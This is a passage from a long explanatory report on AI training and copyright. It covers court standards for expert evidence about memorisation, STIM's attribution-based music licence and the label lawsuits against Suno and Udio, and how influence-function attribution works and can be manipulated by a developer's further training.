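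The defendants' objection is too broad if it means that no expert may use a language model as an instrument. A chemist can testify about a machine's reading if there is evidence that the machine works. An expert can collect the same kind of evidence for a language model. He could give it several hundred outputs, including some he knows contain memorised text, without telling it which ones they are, and count its mistakes. He could also reword the questions to see whether the answers change.

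If the judge made no mistakes on 200 outputs without memorised text, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 such outputs without a mistake.

ChatGPT, the judge, may itself also have been trained on the authors' books. It might then recognise a character or a turn of phrase and treat a vague resemblance as memorisation. For verbatim copying, an expert could avoid this problem by comparing the words directly, as the experts in the OpenAI litigation did.

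Style is harder to measure, and less useful in court because copyright doesn't protect it. Evidence of imitation might support the market dilution argument. But an opinion that a model has memorised "styles and works" needs to distinguish between them, or a jury might mistake good pastiche for stored text.

### The standard for expert evidence

Federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements, so the paper's phrase "low bar" is somewhat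 optimistic.

The Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993) lists questions that can help a judge assess a method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method need not satisfy all of them, and there is no maximum error rate.

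In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Bibas's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) reduced the test for expert testimony to a qualified expert, a reliable method and a reasonable fit between the testimony and the case. Fit could be a serious problem for membership inference. A test might prove that the final version of DBRX did not train on a book and still be irrelevant to whether Databricks copied the book while developing the model. It could be very relevant, though, to a claim that the final model contains the book.

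Statistical tests for training also lack agreed standards. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools for image and video models, including methods for verifying that a developer used particular data. It lists standardised evaluation and explainable evidence among the open challenges. Without agreed tests, two experts can choose different comparison sets and thresholds and both claim to have followed normal practice.

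Judges have not automatically rejected evidence because AI was involved. A federal court in New York admitted an engineering opinion in a case about an axe, even though the expert had asked ChatGPT a question after finishing his report. The court saw "little risk" that this had impaired his judgment, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. The Mosaic dispute is harder for the authors because their expert used a language model to produce the measurement, rather than to confirm an opinion he already held.

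By contrast, a federal court in Washington state excluded expert opinions from a report with invented citations, which a lawyer had generated with two AI tools. The court found that the citations made the opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The failure was that apparently none of the experts had checked what the tools produced. An expert who validates a language model's judgments against known examples is in a much stronger position.

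Breyer had not ruled on the Mosaic expert by early December 2026. He will hear the motions to exclude two witnesses on December 18, together with both sides' motions for summary judgment. He could exclude only part of an expert's testimony, for example by admitting an opinion about reproduced passages but not one about style. In *Avila v. Ford Motor Company*, another judge in the district granted motions to exclude experts' opinions only in part.

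### How much error a court will accept

No court has set an acceptable error rate for evidence that a model trained on a work, and rulings on other evidence offer only rough guidance. In 2023 a New York state judge admitted an AI program's DNA match in a murder case and left criticism of the program to cross-examination, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*. New York state courts don't apply Rule 702, but the judge's reasoning would help any expert who relies on an imperfect tool, because it lets the jury weigh the tool's weaknesses.

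In Bartz, a more direct comparison, Judge Alsup accepted the pirate library's catalogue without anyone knowing its true error rate, but the parties could look up doubtful entries and correct them. A membership test with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of a million books that a developer never used, and nobody could tell which ones without the training records.

| Evidence | Risk of a false match | What it can miss |
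|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of downloaded files | Mislabelled entries, which the parties can check | Books from other sources |
| Extraction of long passages | Almost none for memorisation, though the text may come from another copy | Most books that the model trained on but did not memorise |
| Membership inference on one book | Unknown without a fair comparison set | Books that left only a faint trace |
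| A copyright trap that ranks first of 1,000 | One in 1,000 for each trap | Works without a trap, or whose trap the developer filtered out |
| A language model's judgment | Unknown until someone validates it | Unknown until someone validates it |

Among the statistical methods, error rates are clearest for traps and least certain for membership inference on existing books. An imperfect test may still be useful at the start of a case. When Breyer dismissed the DBRX claim in 2025, he asked for a factual basis for the authors' belief, not proof. Databricks had published the weights of DBRX, so the authors could have run a test without its permission. A positive result with a fair comparison set might have made their allegation plausible, and discovery could then have confirmed or refuted it.

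By summary judgment, the authors had better evidence than that, and one of their arguments barely depends on what the models learned. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the defendants, the authors contend that a transformative purpose cannot excuse training unless the developer licensed or lawfully acquired every copy in the dataset. EFF calls this a new "data provenance requirement" and says Alsup expressly declined to decide Bartz on such a rule. If Breyer accepts the authors' argument, MosaicML's admission about Books3 will matter far more than ChatGPT's output about MosaicML's models.

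## The Swedish music licence: paying creators by influence

Copyright law does not entitle songwriters to payment when their work influences new music without being copied, but a contract can. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish non-profit that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched a licence that requires AI companies to estimate which works influenced the music their models generate. STIM intends to divide part of the licence money according to those estimates.

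### What the licence covers

STIM's *License for AI services* allows a licensee to train one version of a music model on the licensed works, and requires a new licence to retrain it. The model's users can generate music and may be able to release it on streaming services. Using the music in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film requires a separate agreement.

Any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply for the licence, according to the launch statement, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

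STIM deliberately kept the catalogue small. It asked songwriters and publishers individually and included only the works of those who agreed, starting with recordings from its subscription music service, Cora Music. A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. STIM normally licenses only compositions, but this first version covers both.

STIM divides creators' payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide the payment for generated music by attribution, so a song that had more influence on the outputs would earn more. In *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*, STIM's Simon Gozzi tells Desmarais that AI companies pay through a mix of licence fees and revenue shares. He would not say whether the deal compensates anyone for music that AI companies had already scraped.

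The launch statement said attribution would make revenues "auditable in real time". STIM is more cautious in its guidance to members, where it calls attribution "relatively new and untested". At first, licensees must submit monthly analyses of their generated music so that STIM can evaluate the technology. Where attribution proves unreliable, STIM will instead pay according to how the service used each work in training.

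That fallback depends on a provenance record, which should be easy to keep here because the parties know from the start which works the licensee received. The news publishers suing OpenAI spent months trying to establish which of their works OpenAI had obtained.

STIM does not appear to have published any payment figures by early December 2026, and the revenue shares are undisclosed. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found no examples of payments soon after the launch.

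### How Sureel's method is said to work

Licensees must use an attribution provider that STIM has approved, and STIM prefers the start-up Sureel. Sureel's technology is proprietary, so outsiders know little about it. Warner Music Group's marketing description says the technology creates "AI DNA" for each work by breaking it into component parts, then traces how models use those parts. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* gives a little more detail from a patent. During training, the system learns "static attribution vectors", which are lists of numbers. When the model later generates a song, the system uses these vectors to estimate the percentage of influence from each training example.

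A developer therefore has to build Sureel's technology into the training process. A model trained without it lacks these vectors and would have to be retrained to get them. This rules out the models that Suno and Udio, two popular music generators, had already trained when STIM launched its licence.

Some attribution methods avoid this limitation. Researchers can calculate influence scores for a finished model if they have its weights and training data, but developers rarely give outsiders both. A songwriter who suspects Suno of using a song, or a safety auditor who wants to know where a model learned something, would still need the developer's cooperation.

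STIM's launch statement described Sureel's attribution technology as "neutral, third-party". In June 2026 Warner agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel is to continue as a standalone platform serving the whole industry. Warner owns a great deal of music, and every percentage point that goes to a Warner song comes out of someone else's share. Other rights holders therefore have good reason to want an independent audit, even though there is no evidence that Sureel favours Warner.

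### The suits against Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Suno has told the court that it trained on practically every decent-quality music file available on the open internet, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Both companies argue that this was fair use. By early December 2026 the disputes stood as follows:

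| Record company | Against Suno | Against Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Two suits pending | Settled October 2025 |
| Sony | Two suits pending | Two suits pending |
| Warner | Settled November 2025 | Settled November 2025 |

The labels' second suits against Suno and Udio are much larger than their first. Universal and Sony first sued Suno over 560 recordings, and in September 2026 they filed another suit over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony's second suit against Udio covers thousands of recordings and came after a judge refused to let Sony expand its first.

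Attribution could contribute little to the Suno cases, because Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube, as PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. The main dispute is over fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno has asked for the second case to be paused until there is a fair use ruling in the first, where motions for judgment without trial are due in June 2027.

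#### What the settlements require

Universal's settlement with Udio included a payment of undisclosed size. Artists who opt in will be paid for both training and outputs, according to Music Connection. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* reports that Udio also agreed to keep users' creations inside a "walled garden" and to add filtering and fingerprinting. Fingerprinting can detect copies of a known recording from their sound, but it does not measure influence.

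Warner's agreement with Suno also lets artists choose whether to take part, according to MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control*. Suno said it would stop free users from downloading songs and set monthly download limits for paying users, and it bought the concert-listing service Songkick from Warner (Barchart, *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*).

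None of these announced terms requires anyone to trace outputs to individual songs. The full agreements are private, so they could contain such a requirement.

Suno had a chance to build in attribution when it replaced its older models in September 2026. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno trained its new v6 models "from the ground up" on licensed Warner music and data from its users, along with technical and preference "learnings" from earlier models. Suno does not appear to have said that v6 uses Sureel.

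Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony allege Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. If Suno's older models did shape v6, a recording could have influenced v6 without being in its training files, and a provenance record covering only those files would not show that influence.

Even a perfect attribution tool would not determine who gets paid. Labels earn money from Suno's v6 now, but artists must wait for a later product, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the musicians. The labels answer that their existing agreement with the union doesn't cover AI compensation.

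#### Did the lawsuits create the licence?

Sureel dates from 2022, according to 陳 (2026), in *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*. That is about two years before the record companies sued, so their lawsuits cannot have prompted its founding. The settlements cannot have prompted STIM's licence either, because it launched a month before the first one.

The lawsuits may still have made the licence easier to sell. In its launch statement, STIM offers AI firms "legal certainty", which is more valuable when competitors are in court. But STIM presents the licence mainly as a response to lost income, citing a forecast that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenues by 2028. Warner bought Sureel about seven months after settling with Suno and Udio. The settlements may have given Warner a reason to want Sureel's technology, though Warner's stated aim was the broader one of ensuring that artists benefit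 when AI uses their work.

Canada's largest music rights organisation, SOCAN, has also taken up attribution, with no known connection to a lawsuit. In July 2026 it recognised the company Musical AI as an approved technology partner, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). Musical AI analyses a generated song and estimates separately how much each licensed recording and each composition influenced it. The two organisations will explore tools for consent, attribution and reporting, but the agreement doesn't create a royalty system.

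### Sounding like a song and depending on it

Suppose a user asks a music model for a reggae song with an accordion and gets a standard reggae beat with a short accordion solo. The training data contains a reggae dance track with almost the same tempo and bass line as the output, and 300 other tracks with much the same beat. It also contains a slow reggae ballad that sounds quite different but is one of the few reggae recordings with an accordion.

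A similarity search would rank the dance track above the ballad. But if the developer retrained the model without the dance track, the output would hardly change, because the model could learn the beat from the other 300 tracks. If the developer left out the ballad instead, the solo might sound more like an organ. The output therefore depends more on the ballad, although both songs belong to the same genre and the dance track sounds more like the output.

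If STIM paid by counterfactual influence in this example, each of the 301 tracks with the standard beat would earn close to nothing, even though the model learned to play reggae from them as a group. This is because removing any one track has almost no effect.

#### Testing four music models

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (November 2026), Han, Liu and colleagues examined this kind of dependence in four music models, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic. They trained each model further on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks in MTG-Jamendo, a collection of music under Creative Commons licences. Each model then generated 480 pieces, five from each of 96 prompts covering 12 genres.

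The researchers used six attribution methods to score the influence of every training segment on every generated piece, producing 14.4 million scores per model for each method. Broadly, the methods compare how a training segment and a generated piece would each change the model's weights.

They then sorted the generated pieces into 12 groups by how they depended on the training segments. If folk outputs depended mostly on folk recordings and techno outputs on techno, the groups should roughly match the genres, but they hardly did. Two pieces from the same group had the same genre between 9% and 20% of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with 8% for random grouping. Comparing the groups with features of the sound, such as timbre and harmony, gave at most 28%, against about 10% to 12% by chance.

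The relationship is therefore weak. The test is also indirect, because it compares generated pieces with each other rather than with the recordings that influenced them. A more direct 2023 study of music generation by Deng and colleagues, which Han and colleagues cite, found that similarity and influence agreed poorly on average. Some recordings that sounded like an output even had a negative influence on it. The two measures agreed on the most influential recordings, so a similarity search may still find the largest contributors but be inaccurate for most of the others.

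#### Recordings that influence everything

Earlier research had found that a few training examples rank among the most influential for almost every output. Han and colleagues therefore split each score into three parts. Suppose a segment scores 5 for one piece, averages 4 across that piece's group and averages 3 across all 480 pieces. Its global influence is 3, its group influence is 1, and the remaining 1 is specific to that piece.

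Global and group influence were greater than chance would produce under every method, but the amounts differed. For the larger InspireMusic model, the global part accounted for 2% of the variation in scores under one method and 65% under another, even though the recordings were the same. A collecting society's choice of method could therefore change who gets paid.

Even after a method is chosen, the specific part depends on how the analyst groups the outputs. When the researchers grouped them by pattern of influence instead of genre, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores changed under three of the methods, and between 20% and 36% changed under the others.

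To test whether the scores reflected real dependence, the researchers retrained the model without the 3,000 highest-scoring segments at a given level and compared it with a model trained without 3,000 random segments. They did this for two of the six methods. On average, removing the high-scoring segments always made the model less likely to generate the pieces that the scores had linked to them.

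This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but it falls far short of justifying a royalty for one song. Removing a tenth of the training segments lowered the average probability of each token (a small unit of sound) by less than 2.5% relative to the comparison. Removing one song would have a far smaller effect, and Han and colleagues note that results from removing single examples can vary between training runs. They did not test Sureel's method, which could be better or worse.

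### Influence, equal shares or a flat fee

Equal shares can be unfair because a recording that contributed nothing useful earns as much as one that shaped thousands of generated songs, and an owner can collect more by dividing music into many short tracks. Payment by influence would correct this if the measurements were accurate. It could also reward a songwriter for unusual work that the model cannot easily replace, such as the accordion ballad.

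Gozzi says another advantage of STIM's model is that rights holders earn more as demand for an AI service grows. But that advantage comes from taking a share of revenue, which does not require attribution. STIM could collect the same share and divide it equally among rights holders.

Global influence makes attribution a risky way to divide the money. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 works and one recording gets 2% of the influence score for every output. That recording would receive 20 times an equal share, even if no user ever asked for anything like it. Han and colleagues think global influence is closer to a reason for a general training payment. STIM already makes a training payment, so if it divided the other stream by raw scores, it would pay that recording again for much the same contribution.

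The simplest alternative is a flat fee. Drew Silverstein, president of the music company SourceAudio, calls attribution "flawed in AI" and prefers a price agreed at the point of training, which could recur every year. Jaybird's *IEEE Spectrum* quotes his comments, along with a warning that attribution could draw creative workers into more "baroque and opaque arms races". A flat fee needs only a provenance record of which works the developer used. But the parties must set the price before they know what the model will earn, which could leave songwriters with very little from a successful service. An annual fee reduces this risk because the parties can renegotiate it.

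For now, equal shares of a revenue-based payment look like the better choice. They are crude, but a songwriter can check the calculation, and the Bartz settlement shows that a flat rate can work for hundreds of thousands of works. The case for paying by influence would be stronger if STIM used its small catalogue to test Sureel's scores. Songfox could retrain its model without a set of high-scoring works, retrain it again without a random set, and publish the difference. The monthly analyses can't replace this test because they include the scores but no comparison with a retrained model. STIM would also need to know whether a licensee can manipulate the scores, since the licensee controls the training.

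## The Dartmouth experiment: how a developer can lower what it owes

A developer can cut the payments that attribution awards to authors by training its model further in ordinary ways, at least if the model is very small. In *FU-AUTHOR*, a workshop paper from Dartmouth College, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) lowered the authors' share of each dollar from $0.72 to $0.26 without changing the authors' books or the software that calculated the scores. This works because of how that software estimates influence.

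### From retraining to the influence function

The direct way to measure a book's counterfactual influence is to retrain the model without it. If a training run cost $1 million, retraining once without each of the 482,460 works in the Bartz settlement would cost about $482 billion. Even one run per work would not be enough, because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can differ.

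Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, which is high if the model predicts z badly. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises:

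average loss + ε × L(z, θ)

The best weights shift by a small amount, Δ. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum must be zero. A gradient (written ∇) is a list with one number for each weight, which says how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradient of the average loss was already zero at the old weights, so for a small shift:

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

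H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, the other examples keep z from moving the weights far in that direction. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

Leaving z out is the same as setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on an output y, multiply the shift in the weights by the gradient of the loss on y:

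change in loss on y without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(y, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The formula measures how well the loss gradients of the output and the example line up after a correction for curvature. A positive result means the model would have been less likely to produce y if it had not trained on z.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight has to fit the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its loss on each is half the squared distance between the weight and the number. The best weight is the average, 6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 12 will shift the weight by (6 − 12)/4, or −1.5. The true shift is −2, since the other three numbers average 4. With thousands of numbers the error would be negligible.

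The formula predicts no shift for the number 6, which is exactly right because 2, 4 and 12 also average 6. The model already fits the 6 perfectly, so the 6 has a gradient of zero and gets no credit. This is fair because the model would have fitted the 6 without seeing it. It is much less fair if a model fits an example only because it trained on that example, and the Dartmouth experiment depends on this difference.

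The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of a neural network. In a network with 2,616 weights, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. Later researchers found that the estimates get worse as networks grow deeper and wider, according to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024). Some replaced the Hessian with a better-behaved substitute and stopped using retraining without one example as the standard for judging the estimates.

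### TRAK and LoGra

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Computing the gradients for all of a large language model's training data often costs more than $1 million, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). TRAK and LoGra, the two methods in the Dartmouth experiment, save money by compressing the gradients.

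Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as if it were linear near its final weights, so that a gradient can stand in for each example. They multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter but roughly preserves how well any two gradients line up. Then they apply a known formula for linear classifiers:

score of z for output y = φ(y)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

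Here φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer on z. The inverse in the middle takes the place of H⁻¹. TRAK averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. In tests on image and text classifiers, it was about as accurate as a method that retrains thousands of models, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation.

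In each layer of a network, the gradient combines the signal entering the layer with the error signal coming back. LoGra compresses the two signals before combining them, so it never has to build the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights, the compression matrices take up about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes. The software stores the compressed gradients of the training data once and compares each new output with them.

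Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with a billion tokens of text. The best earlier method would have needed 11,300 hours on a high-end chip to score 256 outputs, and LoGra made the comparisons about 6,500 times faster. But a billion tokens is less than 0.01% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

### Checking the scores against retraining

Park and colleagues test an attribution method by using it to predict the results of retraining. They take 100 random halves of the training data. For each half, they add up the scores of its examples to predict how a model trained on that half will behave on a given output. Then they train the models and compare the predicted ranking of the models with the real one. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was correct, and 0 means the scores didn't help predict it.

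A second test is to retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples, as Han and colleagues did with their music models. Choe and colleagues used both tests on small models, with up to 1,800 rounds of retraining. For large models, they could only judge whether the top-scoring examples seemed relevant, and some did not. When they asked a Pythia model about the pros and cons of having robots in every home, the highest-scoring example for its answer was a news report about a criminal sentencing.

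Influence estimates can be much more accurate. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes influence by working backwards through every step of training, rather than from the final weights alone. Its predictions of the effect of removing random 1% portions of the training data had a correlation with the actual effect of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the first and did no better than guessing on the second.

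MAGIC also fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. It therefore estimates what would have happened to one specific model, whereas most methods estimate what would happen on average if the developer trained a new one. A court would usually want to know about the specific model. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which proposes approximations that need less compute, notes that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each output. One pass might be practical in a large lawsuit, but a royalty service would need one for every song or story.

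A method can also predict the results of retraining fairly well on average and still direct payment to the wrong people. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact from the training data of small language models. They retrained the models and kept only the cases in which the model had lost that construction or fact. Then they checked what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. The share was as high as 86% for one construction but never above 35% for facts.

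In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences with the highest influence scores for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. A royalty based on these scores would go mostly to people who had written about Paris or France without connecting them. Such sentences may have helped the model indirectly, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

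### Twenty books and a third-party auditor

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to change the scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) had already shown that someone could deliberately change them in simple classifiers. Keating and colleagues tried to do the same with a model that generates text.

They took their payment rule from Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, who proposed royalties for AI music based on influence. For each generated token, the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores receive equal shares. The authors' share is the average, over all the tokens checked, of:

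number of authors' examples in the top 1,000 / 1,000

The model had about 11 million weights and predicted text one character at a time. Keating and colleagues trained it from scratch on 20 popular public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick*, *Dracula* and *Middlemarch*. They assumed the developer owed payment for 15 books and could use the other five for free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model continued ten excerpts from each book, and the researchers calculated scores at five points in each continuation, for 1,000 points in total.

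The rules favoured the authors. An independent auditor had genuine copies of the books, examined the model that produced the text and chose the attribution method. The developer could only train the model further, without knowing the method or ever seeing a score.

Keating and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the 15 authors' books. They then tried combining this with unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make the five free books harder to predict. The combined training minimises:

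average loss on the authors' books − average loss on the free books

Unlearning can destabilise a model, so they capped its strength and tested a weak and a strong version.

| Further training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Outputs a model judge matched to the right book | Next-token accuracy on authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 0.674 | 0.681 |
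| Fine-tuning | $0.65 | $0.67 | 0.824 | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 0.792 | 0.580 |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 0.821 | 0.484 |

The rest of each dollar went to the free books, so the developer kept it. Some authors lost much more than average. With strong unlearning, the worst-hit author's share fell from $0.13 to $0.01 under TRAK and from $0.11 to $0.06 under LoGra.

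In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained a model on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the manipulation, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from $0.45 to $0.10, and most of the credit went to Shakespeare.

### Why a well-learned book earns less

This happens because TRAK's formula includes the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next character. Suppose p is 0.9 for both a passage from an author's book and one from a free book, so the factor is 0.1 for each. Fine-tuning then raises p to 0.98 for the author's passage, and unlearning lowers it to 0.5 for the free passage. The factors are now 0.02 and 0.5, so if nothing else has changed, the free passage gets 25 times as much credit.

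LoGra's formula has no such factor, but the gradient of the loss shrinks in the same way as p approaches 1. Koh and Liang noticed in 2017 that high-loss examples get more influence. Choe and colleagues later warned that a few examples with very large gradients can dominate the results.

The model may predict the author's passage so well only because it trained on that book repeatedly. Retraining without the book could then make a large difference, but the gradient in the formula is small, as it was for the number 6. Safety researchers who use influence functions to trace a bad tendency could be misled in the same way if the model has thoroughly learned the examples that caused it.

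One possible defence is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Choe and colleagues used a similar correction in their large experiments. But when Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their gradients, 22% of the most influential sentences for facts were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this distortion to the normalisation, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. A rights holder could exploit this by cutting works into fragments.

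### How far the result goes

Keating and colleagues have good evidence that further training can shift the payments, but weaker evidence that the developer keeps the value of the authors' work. They had GPT-4o judge which of the 20 books each output sounded like. Its success rate rose from 67% to 82%, but outputs that recited passages or repeated characters' names would also be easy to recognise. The model's next-token accuracy on unseen text from the authors' books fell from 0.681 to 0.484, a 29% loss that few companies would accept to save on royalties.

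The weak version of unlearning is more worrying. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it reduced the authors' payment under TRAK by another 18 cents of each dollar, while accuracy fell only from 0.605 to 0.580. A developer that already planned to fine-tune on those books might accept that loss of accuracy to owe less.

The starting share of $0.72 is also weak evidence that the attribution worked. The authors owned 15 of the 20 books, and three quarters of the prompts came from those books. Perfect attribution would therefore have paid them about $0.75, but so would choosing training examples at random if the books were equally long. Keating and colleagues did not retrain the model without particular books, so nobody knows how far the scores were from the true influence before or after the manipulation. They also gave no error bars, which they said would have taken too much computing.

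The model is about 700 times smaller than an 8-billion-weight Llama. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion weights, but using larger models would not be enough to settle the question. A convincing test would leave out groups of books, repeat both the original and the further training, and compare the change in outputs with the change in payments. Both stages would need to be run several times, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect of a few books. The test should also measure how well the model does the work that customers pay for, in addition to how closely its prose resembles Melville's.

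The test should also use realistic free data. In the experiment, the developer damaged the model's knowledge of a quarter of its library. A real developer could instead damage its knowledge of text it doesn't need, such as old product listings, and lose almost nothing. A company would have most reason to try this version, but nobody has shown that such text would receive enough credit to displace the authors' books.

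The payment rule may matter more than the attribution method. Shifting credit to free data saves a developer money only if the share credited to that data is deducted from what authors are paid. If the developer owes a fixed share of revenue and a collecting society divides all of it among rights holders, as STIM plans to, shifting credit does not reduce what the developer owes. The developer could still favour one rights holder over another, which would be a concern if it had an owner or partner in the music business.

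### A counterfactual test for infringement

Influence could also decide whether an output infringes copyright at all. The economists Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. If C is the collection of training works and g(C) is everything a model trained on C can generate, then output y infringes on work c when:

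y is in g(C), but y is not in g(C without c)

The usual test for infringement, substantial similarity, compares the output with the work, regardless of what the model needed to produce it. Liang and Lu had ChatGPT write a passage in the manner of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The passage copies none of McCarthy's sentences, so it probably doesn't infringe under that test, but it would under their rule if the model could not have written it without the novel.

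The rule can also excuse close copies. In one of their examples, works are points on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and the model can generate anything between two works it has. An output at 0.5 infringes the work at 1 because the model could not generate it without that work. An exact copy of the work at 0 does not infringe, because the model could generate it by blending the other two. A formulaic novel could therefore lose its protection even against verbatim copying. Liang and Lu avoid that result by offering their rule as an addition to existing law, not a replacement.

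They prove that if new works rarely differ much from existing ones, almost every possible output becomes permissible once the collection is large enough. If breakthroughs keep occurring, some outputs continue to depend on a single work. So the rule would protect a highly original novelist better than a writer of conventional thrillers. Authors can improve their position by suing together, for the same reason that the similar reggae tracks mattered only as a group.

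#### Could a court apply it?

Liang and Lu suggest retraining, unlearning, influence functions or a comparison with independently trained models. For memorised text, retraining would often give a clear result, as the results for unseen books in the study by Cooper and colleagues suggest. But a court can already see that a verbatim passage is similar to the original, so the new test would add little.

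The test would make more difference in cases of imitation, where it is much harder to apply. Since no text has zero probability, "could not have generated" must mean "would have been much less likely to generate", and a court would need to decide how much less. Any particular paragraph in McCarthy's style is also very improbable, with or without *The Road*. It is more useful to ask whether the model could still write something like it without the book, but that requires a judgement about similarity, which the test was supposed to replace. The model may also have learned the style from McCarthy's other novels or from his imitators.

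Influence functions don't solve this, because they estimate a small change in the probability of one exact output. TRAK and LoGra scores would be poor evidence of necessity even if nobody had manipulated them. MAGIC is more accurate, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% portions of the data rather than one author's books.

Comparing independent models is the most practical option today. A model could, for example, learn the quotations from Coates's book that researchers extracted from Phi 4 from other sources. Another model's failure to imitate McCarthy is weaker evidence, because that model may lack *The Road* or may simply be a worse writer.

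A developer could get around the rule even if the measurement were perfect. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the training data always enlarges the set of permissible outputs, because it gives the model another source for the same material. A developer could therefore have its model write hundreds of imitations of a novel and train the next version on them. If a court then asked what that version could do without the novel, the answer would be based on a model still trained on the imitations.

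The court would have to remove the imitations along with the novel. Liang and Lu already do this when one company builds on another's model, since an output can infringe a work that only the first model was trained on. As with Suno's v6, a court would need a provenance record that also covers the earlier model.

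## European and Californian disclosure laws: what developers must publish

The plaintiffs in Mosaic lost an early claim because they had no facts about what Databricks had trained on, and the news publishers could search OpenAI's datasets only because they had already sued. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about training data even if no one has sued. Both laws require descriptions of sources rather than lists of works, so an author usually can't tell from the disclosures whether a developer used a particular book.

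### The EU's public summary

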